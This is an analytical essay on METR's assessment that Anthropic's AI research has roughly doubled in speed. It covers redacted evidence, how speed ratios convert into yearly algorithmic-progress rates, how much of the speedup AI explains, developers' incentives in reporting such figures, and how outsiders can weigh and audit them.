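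The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, singles out the date each model became available to most employees as especially useful. With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

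METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say where a conclusion depended on redacted evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR could not describe included key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

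Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure about it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check.

### About twice as fast, on some tasks

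The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
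| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption gives results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

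METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The overall judgment of "about twice" also draws on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. But METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed.

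METR's judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. Some news coverage omitted this condition, including a summary carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. It also notes that the best models are approaching full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a similar difficulty with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

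### A faster trend or one big jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a line of Anthropic models larger than Opus, scored far above the earlier trend on the company's index. It gained at least half a year of ordinary progress in about two months. Such a jump near the end of the data can look like a faster trend. Part of the jump may also come from the model's size, and outsiders have no reliable figure for its training compute.

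The unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, which rules out a single jump at Mythos with no other change in speed. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read that way. Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's model reports, to METR's 1.9.

There could still have been both a jump and a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the chart has fewer independent points than it seems to.

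*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI's test for acceleration in public data, found a speedup too, but around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the two findings may have the same cause. The slope of the industry's best scores roughly doubled in 2024, mainly because of OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no such change that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in both Epoch AI's public index and AECI.

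On this view, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic did so later. Nobody credited the 2024 speedup to AI agents helping with research, because the agents of the time were not good enough. The difference in timing could also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. OpenAI's speedup came early in METR's baseline period, so the industry's earlier rate was already high.

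METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is over what keeps progress fast now. If the cause was a one-time change in training, the pace should level off or fall back, but if it is AI systems getting better at research, the pace should keep rising. A single year of scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

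### From a speed ratio to a yearly rate

Capability scores rise by roughly equal steps each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor. Progress that is "twice as fast" therefore fits two years of growth in effective compute into one, which squares the yearly multiplier, so 3× would become 9× rather than 6×.

Let c be the yearly growth in training compute, m the old yearly multiplier for algorithmic progress, and s the ratio of the new speed to the old. Effective compute used to grow by c × m a year and now grows by (c × m)^s. If training compute still grows by c, better methods must supply the rest:

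new yearly multiplier = (c × m)^s / c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms previously improved 3× a year, so effective compute grew 15× a year. At twice that speed, effective compute grows 15², or 225×, a year. Dividing by the 5× from training compute leaves 45× a year from algorithmic progress, so the compute needed for a given result halves every 2.2 months.

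| Speed ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Implied yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 3.9× |
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 6.8× |
| 1.4 | All developers' models | 8.9× |
| 1.63 | dprkay's jump plus a steeper slope | 17× |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis | 34× |
| 2 | METR's overall judgment | 45× |
| 3 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 675× |

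The result is this unstable because the ratio is an exponent. Raising the ratio from 1.9 to 2 increases the answer by almost a third, and across METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the answer varies by a factor of 100. The result also depends on the starting values. If methods had been improving at Amodei's 4× a year, twice the speed would imply 80×, and at 2× a year it would imply 20×.

The calculation also assumes that each doubling of effective compute adds as many points to the index as it used to. Reinforcement learning may have changed that, since it helps most on tasks with checkable answers, which are common in benchmarks. If each doubling now adds 1.5 times as many points, scores can rise twice as fast while effective compute grows only 1.33 times as fast as before. The implied rate of algorithmic progress is then about 7× a year instead of 45×.

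Ajeya Cotra makes a more cautious version of this calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She estimates that compute multipliers would have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, which means going from 3× a year to between 16× and 27× a year. Her range is lower because it corresponds to a smaller contribution from training compute, between a third and a half of past progress, compared with about 60% in the example above.

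The 45× figure should therefore not be quoted as METR's estimate or as evidence for the highest outside figures. The firmer result is that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports that METR was confident of this. If the speedup is real, Anthropic's rate of algorithmic progress has risen since Amodei guessed 4× a year in January 2025, but only someone with the internal figures could say by how much.

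### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If overall progress is twice as fast, and the 80% applies to the increase in speed, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said AI had made it worth trying ideas that used to take a day or two to program.

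This mostly means people working faster with AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported early signs of such contributions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but developers also need compute for experiments. If AI lets researchers write up and launch twice as many experiments, the company has a strong reason to provide twice as much compute to run them. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

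speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. Suppose AI doubles labor and Anthropic also doubles research compute. Progress then becomes twice as fast, with 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) coming from labor and 45% from compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. METR had already attributed the remaining 20% to other causes.

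The argument depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, he concedes that AI deserves more of the credit if the cost of extra compute rises steeply. The cost of each extra unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute to bring AI's share back to 80%.

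The right split also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI made it useful, the whole gain would disappear without AI, and 80% is a fair figure for the acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting the effect of a legal limit on research compute.

### Faster researchers and eight times as much code

Several other figures describe how much AI speeds up individual researchers. As expected, they are larger than the overall speedup, because researchers still have to wait for experiments.

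Cotra uses a model in which labor and experiment compute matter about equally, and calculates that AI would need to make researchers roughly 4 to 9 times as fast to double overall progress. She raises this to about 10 times for the present day, because faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement is weak support for either number, because METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

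Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic increased it in step with labor, as Tadepalli suggests, researchers would need to be only about 2 to 3 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries becoming harder to make. The acceleration METR found is therefore compatible with individual researchers speeding up by much less than 10 or 12 times.

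Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in merged code, meaning code that its staff had added to the company's shared software, for the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa examined what this implies in a July note for METR (2026). It is hard to infer research value from the amount of code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that something else changed. AI may have sped up the other work, researchers may be using code in place of it (by testing more ideas instead of thinking longer about each), or much of the extra code may be worth little. Kwa mentions that people may write some of it because coding with AI is fun.

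Kwa guessed that Anthropic's overall research would become twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, which he thought could happen within a year or so. He says that this conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree.

Greenblatt more directly doubted an earlier figure from Anthropic, a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under one straightforward reading he gives, AI would have to help as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. He considered that very unlikely.

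The only controlled experiment among these figures found a smaller speedup. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than a poll, but the study was a pilot with a single, easily measured task. It also compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

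The table puts each figure into Greenblatt's model, with research compute unchanged.

| Measure | Gain in researcher speed | Implied speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Kwa's guess at what would double research | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| Merged code, if all of it were equally useful | 8 times | 3.1 times |
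| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times |

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview also said that the overall research speedup was "well short of" twofold. In this model of research, a true fourfold gain in labor would have produced a speedup of about two, so either the fourfold figure was too high or experiments slowed researchers more than the model assumes.

### What Anthropic told the public before November

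In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and its summary had counted one missing response as negative. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it fully.

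In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though so far by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," a possibility that the public wording left out. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

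The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave a false impression of precision. In the example with 5× compute growth and 3× algorithmic progress, a ratio of 1.97 implies 41× a year and a ratio of 2 implies 45×, a difference much smaller than the measurement uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

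The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 defines dramatic acceleration as a ratio of speeds, replacing the earlier definition of a roughly 1,000-fold yearly rise in effective compute. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. The company can now report crossing the threshold without disclosing how fast its methods improve.

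Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether it met the two conditions is open to dispute. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, when Anthropic may have been progressing slowly rather than at its fastest sustained rate. And if Tadepalli is right, growth in research compute contributed almost as much as AI did. Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

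## What incentives shape developers' figures, and how should an outsider weigh them?

Developers have reasons to overstate how fast their methods improve and reasons to understate it, and one company can have both at once. Incentives alone don't show whether a figure is wrong, or in which direction. An outsider does better to treat the figure as one uncertain measurement and average it with outside estimates of the same quantity, giving it more weight if good evidence supports it.

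### Reasons to give a high figure

Amodei gave his figure of 4× a year in an essay defending US export controls on chips. DeepSeek had just come close to American models at a much lower reported cost, and Nvidia's share price had fallen about 17%. A breakthrough by DeepSeek would have made the controls look futile, but if costs were already falling 4× a year, its result was an ordinary one that happened to come from China.

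His conclusion depends on the rate he assumed. He allowed for 9 to 12 months of progress, plus a factor of 2 for DeepSeek-V3's lower quality.

| Assumed yearly rate | How much cheaper V3 should be than Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| 1.68× (his team's 2020 figure) | 3.0 to 3.4 times |
| 3× (the best-known outside estimate) | 4.6 to 6 times |
| 4× (his guess) | 5.7 to 8 times |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about 5.4 times cheaper. That saving is well ahead of a trend of 1.68× a year but unremarkable against one of 4×. But a rate of 3× would have supported nearly the same conclusion, so Amodei gained little by choosing 4×. A fast rate also complicates the case for his policy, because it means a country with few chips can soon reach any given capability. Amodei answers that companies spend their savings on smarter models, so who leads still depends on the number of chips.

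Fundraising gives companies another reason to report fast progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. He says the company also warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors who accept that plan will pay more for a company whose research is already speeding up.

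In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, including the yearly gain in compute efficiency. They expect that leading companies may publish this figure to advertise their products and attract talent, while companies that lag may prefer not to. If so, the published rates will be higher than the industry average even if all of them are accurate.

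### Reasons to give a low or vague figure

Publishing a precise rate can help competitors. Amodei declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, and Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. Secrecy also benefits the speaker, because nobody can prove a vague figure wrong.

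Safety thresholds can also give a company a reason to report low figures, because it may face extra work or scrutiny once its progress reaches a set speed. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 left out a caveat, included in the private version, that the company might already have passed a factor of 2.

The incentive reverses for estimates of past progress, where a high number can help a company that wants its current progress to look slow. Anthropic's threshold compares current progress with an earlier rate, so overstating the earlier rate makes the threshold harder to reach. In the company's 2024 policy, assuming that post-training improved 3× a year instead of 2× roughly doubled the growth in effective compute needed to cross it. There is no sign that Anthropic chose 3× for this reason.

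Securities law encourages companies to hedge. In the United States, investors can sue over materially misleading statements in a share-offering filing, which discourages boasting. But a company can also be liable for leaving out an important fact, so it can't just stay silent. Anthropic's first filing, as quoted by Cotra, said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. This wording warns investors without giving a rate or a date.

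### What would show that a figure was false?

A motive explains why someone might shade a number, but people with strong motives often report accurately. Better evidence would be any of these:

- an internal estimate of the same quantity, from the same time, that differs from the public one
- a higher rate for investors than for regulators, when both figures cover the same quantity and period
- an independent repeat of the measurement that gives a very different result
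- a record of earlier figures from the same source that mostly turned out wrong in the same direction

Anthropic's August report comes closest to meeting the first of these tests. It hid some uncertainty, but that is less serious than giving a false number. Altman claims that prices fall 10× a year, but his own example works out at 43× a year, so his general claim is the more modest one.

An outsider can also ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the truth were different. If an executive would announce "several-fold" gains whether the true rate was 2× or 20×, an outsider can learn almost nothing from the announcement about which rate is right. An outsider can learn more from a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. Anthropic's admission in November that it had crossed its own safety threshold looks like such a statement, but it also supports the plan the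 company was pitching to investors, so it deserves only a little extra trust.

### Outside researchers have interests too

Striking numbers bring attention to researchers as well as companies. Scher put 60× in the title of his study of catch-up progress, although his best guess was 20×. He has also worked on how to verify international agreements to limit AI development, a cause that fast progress makes more urgent. Google DeepMind helped pay for the benchmark study by Ho, Denain and colleagues. None of this makes their estimates wrong, and Scher published enough detail for readers to recalculate his average.

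Evaluators who work inside companies depend on those companies for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful. All three reviewers work at METR, which had stronger terms for its later assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

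Outsiders can also be too skeptical. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November, METR judged the speedup to be about 2 times. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in its report on the model Claude Opus 5.5, which was closer to METR's figure than Greenblatt's independent forecast was. However, METR's range extends down to 1.3, so Greenblatt may still prove nearly right.

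### Honest mistakes about speed

People misjudge how much AI helps them even when they have nothing to gain. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, 16 software developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points on average. With an error that large, someone who believes AI cut a task's time by 20% may have taken 20% longer. The sample was small and the tools are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that people overestimate AI's help than of how much they overestimate it today.

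In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers that refers back to this result. The participants were engineers, researchers, academics and founders from many organizations rather than one AI company. METR asked them how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The two answers can differ a lot. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project hardly needs a dashboard, this adds little value.

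| What METR asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed of work, early 2026 | 3× |
| Value of work, early 2026 (three versions of the question) | 1.4× to 2× |
| Value of work in March 2025, looking back | 1.3× |
| Value of work in March 2027, looking ahead | 2.5× |

Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people reported gains of at least 10× on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group. METR leans towards thinking they were more accurate because they knew about the earlier experiment, though they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is also far from random.

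If a company's staff gave the same answers as these workers, their reported 3× gain in speed would make software progress 1.8 times as fast in Greenblatt's model of research. Their reported gains in value would make it only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. A company could therefore report a much larger effect by asking about speed instead of value, without anyone lying.

Greenblatt makes a similar criticism of the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure came from a Slack poll of about 130 people, and Greenblatt objects that outsiders can't tell what it means. In Redwood Research's account, he separates several possible meanings:

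- AI helps as much as making every employee four times faster at everything.
- AI helps as much as hiring three more people like each current employee.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last can easily be true even when the others are false, because people take on extra tasks that AI makes easy. A fourfold gain in headcount is also worth less than a fourfold gain in speed, because large teams have to coordinate.

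Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was that AI's help was equivalent to employees working about 1.55 times as fast. He assumes that better methods drive two-thirds of AI progress and that growth in training compute drives the rest. Under that assumption, a true fourfold gain would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast, while a gain of 1.55 would make it only about 1.2 times as fast.

Greenblatt also disputed how Anthropic converted its survey result. The company wrote that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40×, about ten times larger than the one it observed. Greenblatt's model requires only about 5.3×, and he understands that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8×. A 4× gain is therefore close to the safety threshold under his conversion but far from it under Anthropic's. The choice of conversion affects the safety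 conclusion more than any plausible error in the survey.

A sound conclusion can also rest on weak evidence. METR agreed with the conclusion in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the risk was very low, but it did so because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

A company can overestimate its compute savings without meaning to. Suppose it tests 100 small changes that all do nothing, and random variation typically makes each result wrong by about 5% in either direction. About 16 of the changes will appear to save more than 5%, with an average apparent saving of 7.6%. If the company adopts those 16 and multiplies their savings, it will calculate a total saving of 1.076^16, or about 3.2×, even though the changes save nothing. It can catch the error by training one model with all 16 changes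 and comparing it with a model trained using the old recipe.

### When matching figures share a source

The agreement among several figures of about 3× to 4× a year is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figures are not fully independent. Anthropic's 2.8× and Aschenbrenner's 3× both draw on Epoch AI's research, and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cites Amodei's 4× in support of his own view.

Epoch AI also cites AI companies' figures on image recognition as consistent with its view. The best known come from a 2020 OpenAI study that Amodei says his team produced, so they aren't fully independent of Amodei either.

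Statistics gives a measure of how much this overlap matters. If n estimates are equally uncertain and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the uncertainty of their average is:

uncertainty of the average = uncertainty of one estimate × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Averaging four estimates cuts the uncertainty in half if they are independent, but by only 4% if they have a correlation of 0.9. Someone who counts four overlapping figures as four confirmations will be far too confident.

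The same caution applies to OpenAI's 40× a year for prices, which may only repeat Epoch AI's figure for one science test.

### How to weigh a claim

An outsider can handle most claims in six steps:

1. Identify what the number measures, over what period, and at what scale. A fall in price or a gain in research speed can't be averaged with a fall in training compute, and a saving in small models may not hold in large ones.
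2. Look for data or a method. Anyone can repeat the 2020 study of image classifiers, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its 40×.
3. Trace the source. If the claim rests on the study that it seems to confirm, give it no extra weight.
4. Find the outside range for the same quantity.
5. Decide how far to trust the claim, expressed as a factor, and adjust for the speaker's interest. If there is evidence of bias in one direction, such as a record of inflated figures, shift the number. If there is only a motive, allow for a larger error instead.
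6. Average the claim with the outside estimate on a logarithmic scale.

For some claims, how the two figures are weighted hardly matters. If Amodei's 4× and the published 3× measure the same thing, any weighted average lies between 3× and 4×, a trivial difference given the uncertainty in both.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an executive says, without offering data, that the training compute her company needs for a given capability falls 30× a year, counting post-training. Ho's outside guess for the same quantity is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

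The interval runs from five times below 10× to five times above it. Suppose an outsider also trusts the executive's figure to within a factor of five, with the same 80% confidence. Both figures then get equal weight. Because rates multiply from year to year, the outsider should average their logarithms:

(ln 10 + ln 30) / 2 = (2.30 + 3.40) / 2 = 2.85, and e^2.85 ≈ 17

The combined figure is about 17× a year. An ordinary average would give 20×, because it lets the larger number dominate.

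Now suppose that the executive's past figures have tended to be twice too high. The outsider halves her claim to 15× before averaging:

(ln 10 + ln 15) / 2 = (2.30 + 2.71) / 2 = 2.51, and e^2.51 ≈ 12

If the two figures deserve different amounts of trust, each gets a weight proportional to 1 / (ln f)², where the outsider trusts the figure to within a factor of f. The table uses f = 5 for the outside view throughout.

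| Trust in the executive's figure | Combined figure | With a twofold upward bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 25× | 14× |
| Within a factor of 5 | 17× | 12× |
| Within a factor of 20 | 13× | 11× |

Every developer's claim moves the estimate at least a little, but even a well-supported one doesn't replace it. The choice of annual rate has large effects over time because savings compound. After two years, 10× a year becomes a 100-fold saving, 12× about 150-fold, and 17× about 300-fold.

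Combining two independent estimates also reduces the uncertainty. The error on the logarithmic scale shrinks by a factor of √2, so the factor of 5 becomes 5^(1/√2), or about 3.1, and the 80% interval around 17× runs from about 5.5× to 54×. If the executive had partly relied on the same published studies as Ho, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the midpoint would stay at 17× but the interval would widen to between 4.3× and 70×.

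The method assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the trust factors are judgments. Its main advantage is that users must state those judgments, so two readers who disagree about the result can see whether they disagree about the outside evidence or about how much to trust the executive.

### What could companies disclose without giving away techniques?

A company could use its current methods to match an old model's scores while an auditor watched. Suppose the auditor picks a 2024 model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and in 2026 the company matches its scores with 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a 50-fold saving in two years, or about 7× a year. The auditor would publish the ratio and the type of test without revealing how the company achieved the saving. The successful run would use only 2% of the original compute, though the company might need several attempts.

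The auditor should choose the old model, because a company could otherwise pick an unusually inefficient one. Private tests would make it harder to tune the new model to the questions. The auditor should also count the compute behind any larger model that helped to train the new one. A further run on the old model's data would separate core progress from better data, and repeating the comparison at another scale would show whether the saving grows with compute. Even then, the resulting rate would cover only capabilities that the company had already reached, so it could miss progress at the frontier.

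Chan and colleagues propose a less demanding version, in which companies would report the yearly fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score, ideally for both training and use. They note that an accurate figure could require training extra models that the company will never sell, but that an incomplete estimate from existing training runs would still be informative. Their proposed unit, a percentage reduction, is a poor choice for fast progress, and a yearly multiplier would be clearer. Rates of 10× and 30× a year are reductions of 90% and 97%, so a threefold difference looks small.

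The figure could cover one company or the whole industry, and Chan and colleagues expect less resistance to an industry-wide total. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already shared information with one evaluator, METR, in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could collect efficiency figures in the same way and publish only the average.

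Publishing an average of four companies' rates tells each company something about the others. If the published geometric mean were 8× and one company knew its own rate was 5×, it could work out that the other three averaged about 9.4×, but it couldn't tell which of them was ahead or why. With only two participants, each could calculate the other's rate exactly.

Better staff surveys would cost much less. Greenblatt asks Anthropic to publish its survey question and how long people spent answering, and to say whether it considers the survey low-effort. He would prefer a third party to run such surveys across companies, and he values answers from employees who have thought hard about the question more than a representative sample. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers rather than only the people using the tools.

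Companies could also report how they divide computing power between research, training and customers. That would help determine how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI and how much from extra compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect this information confidentially, possibly publishing only industry totals. Their list of priorities, which favors measures that others have neglected, omits compute efficiency, even though that measure bears most directly on the rate of algorithmic progress.

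When a company insists on redactions, the evaluator can at least describe what is missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where a conclusion depends on hidden material, but they still have to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," as METR put it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence itself.
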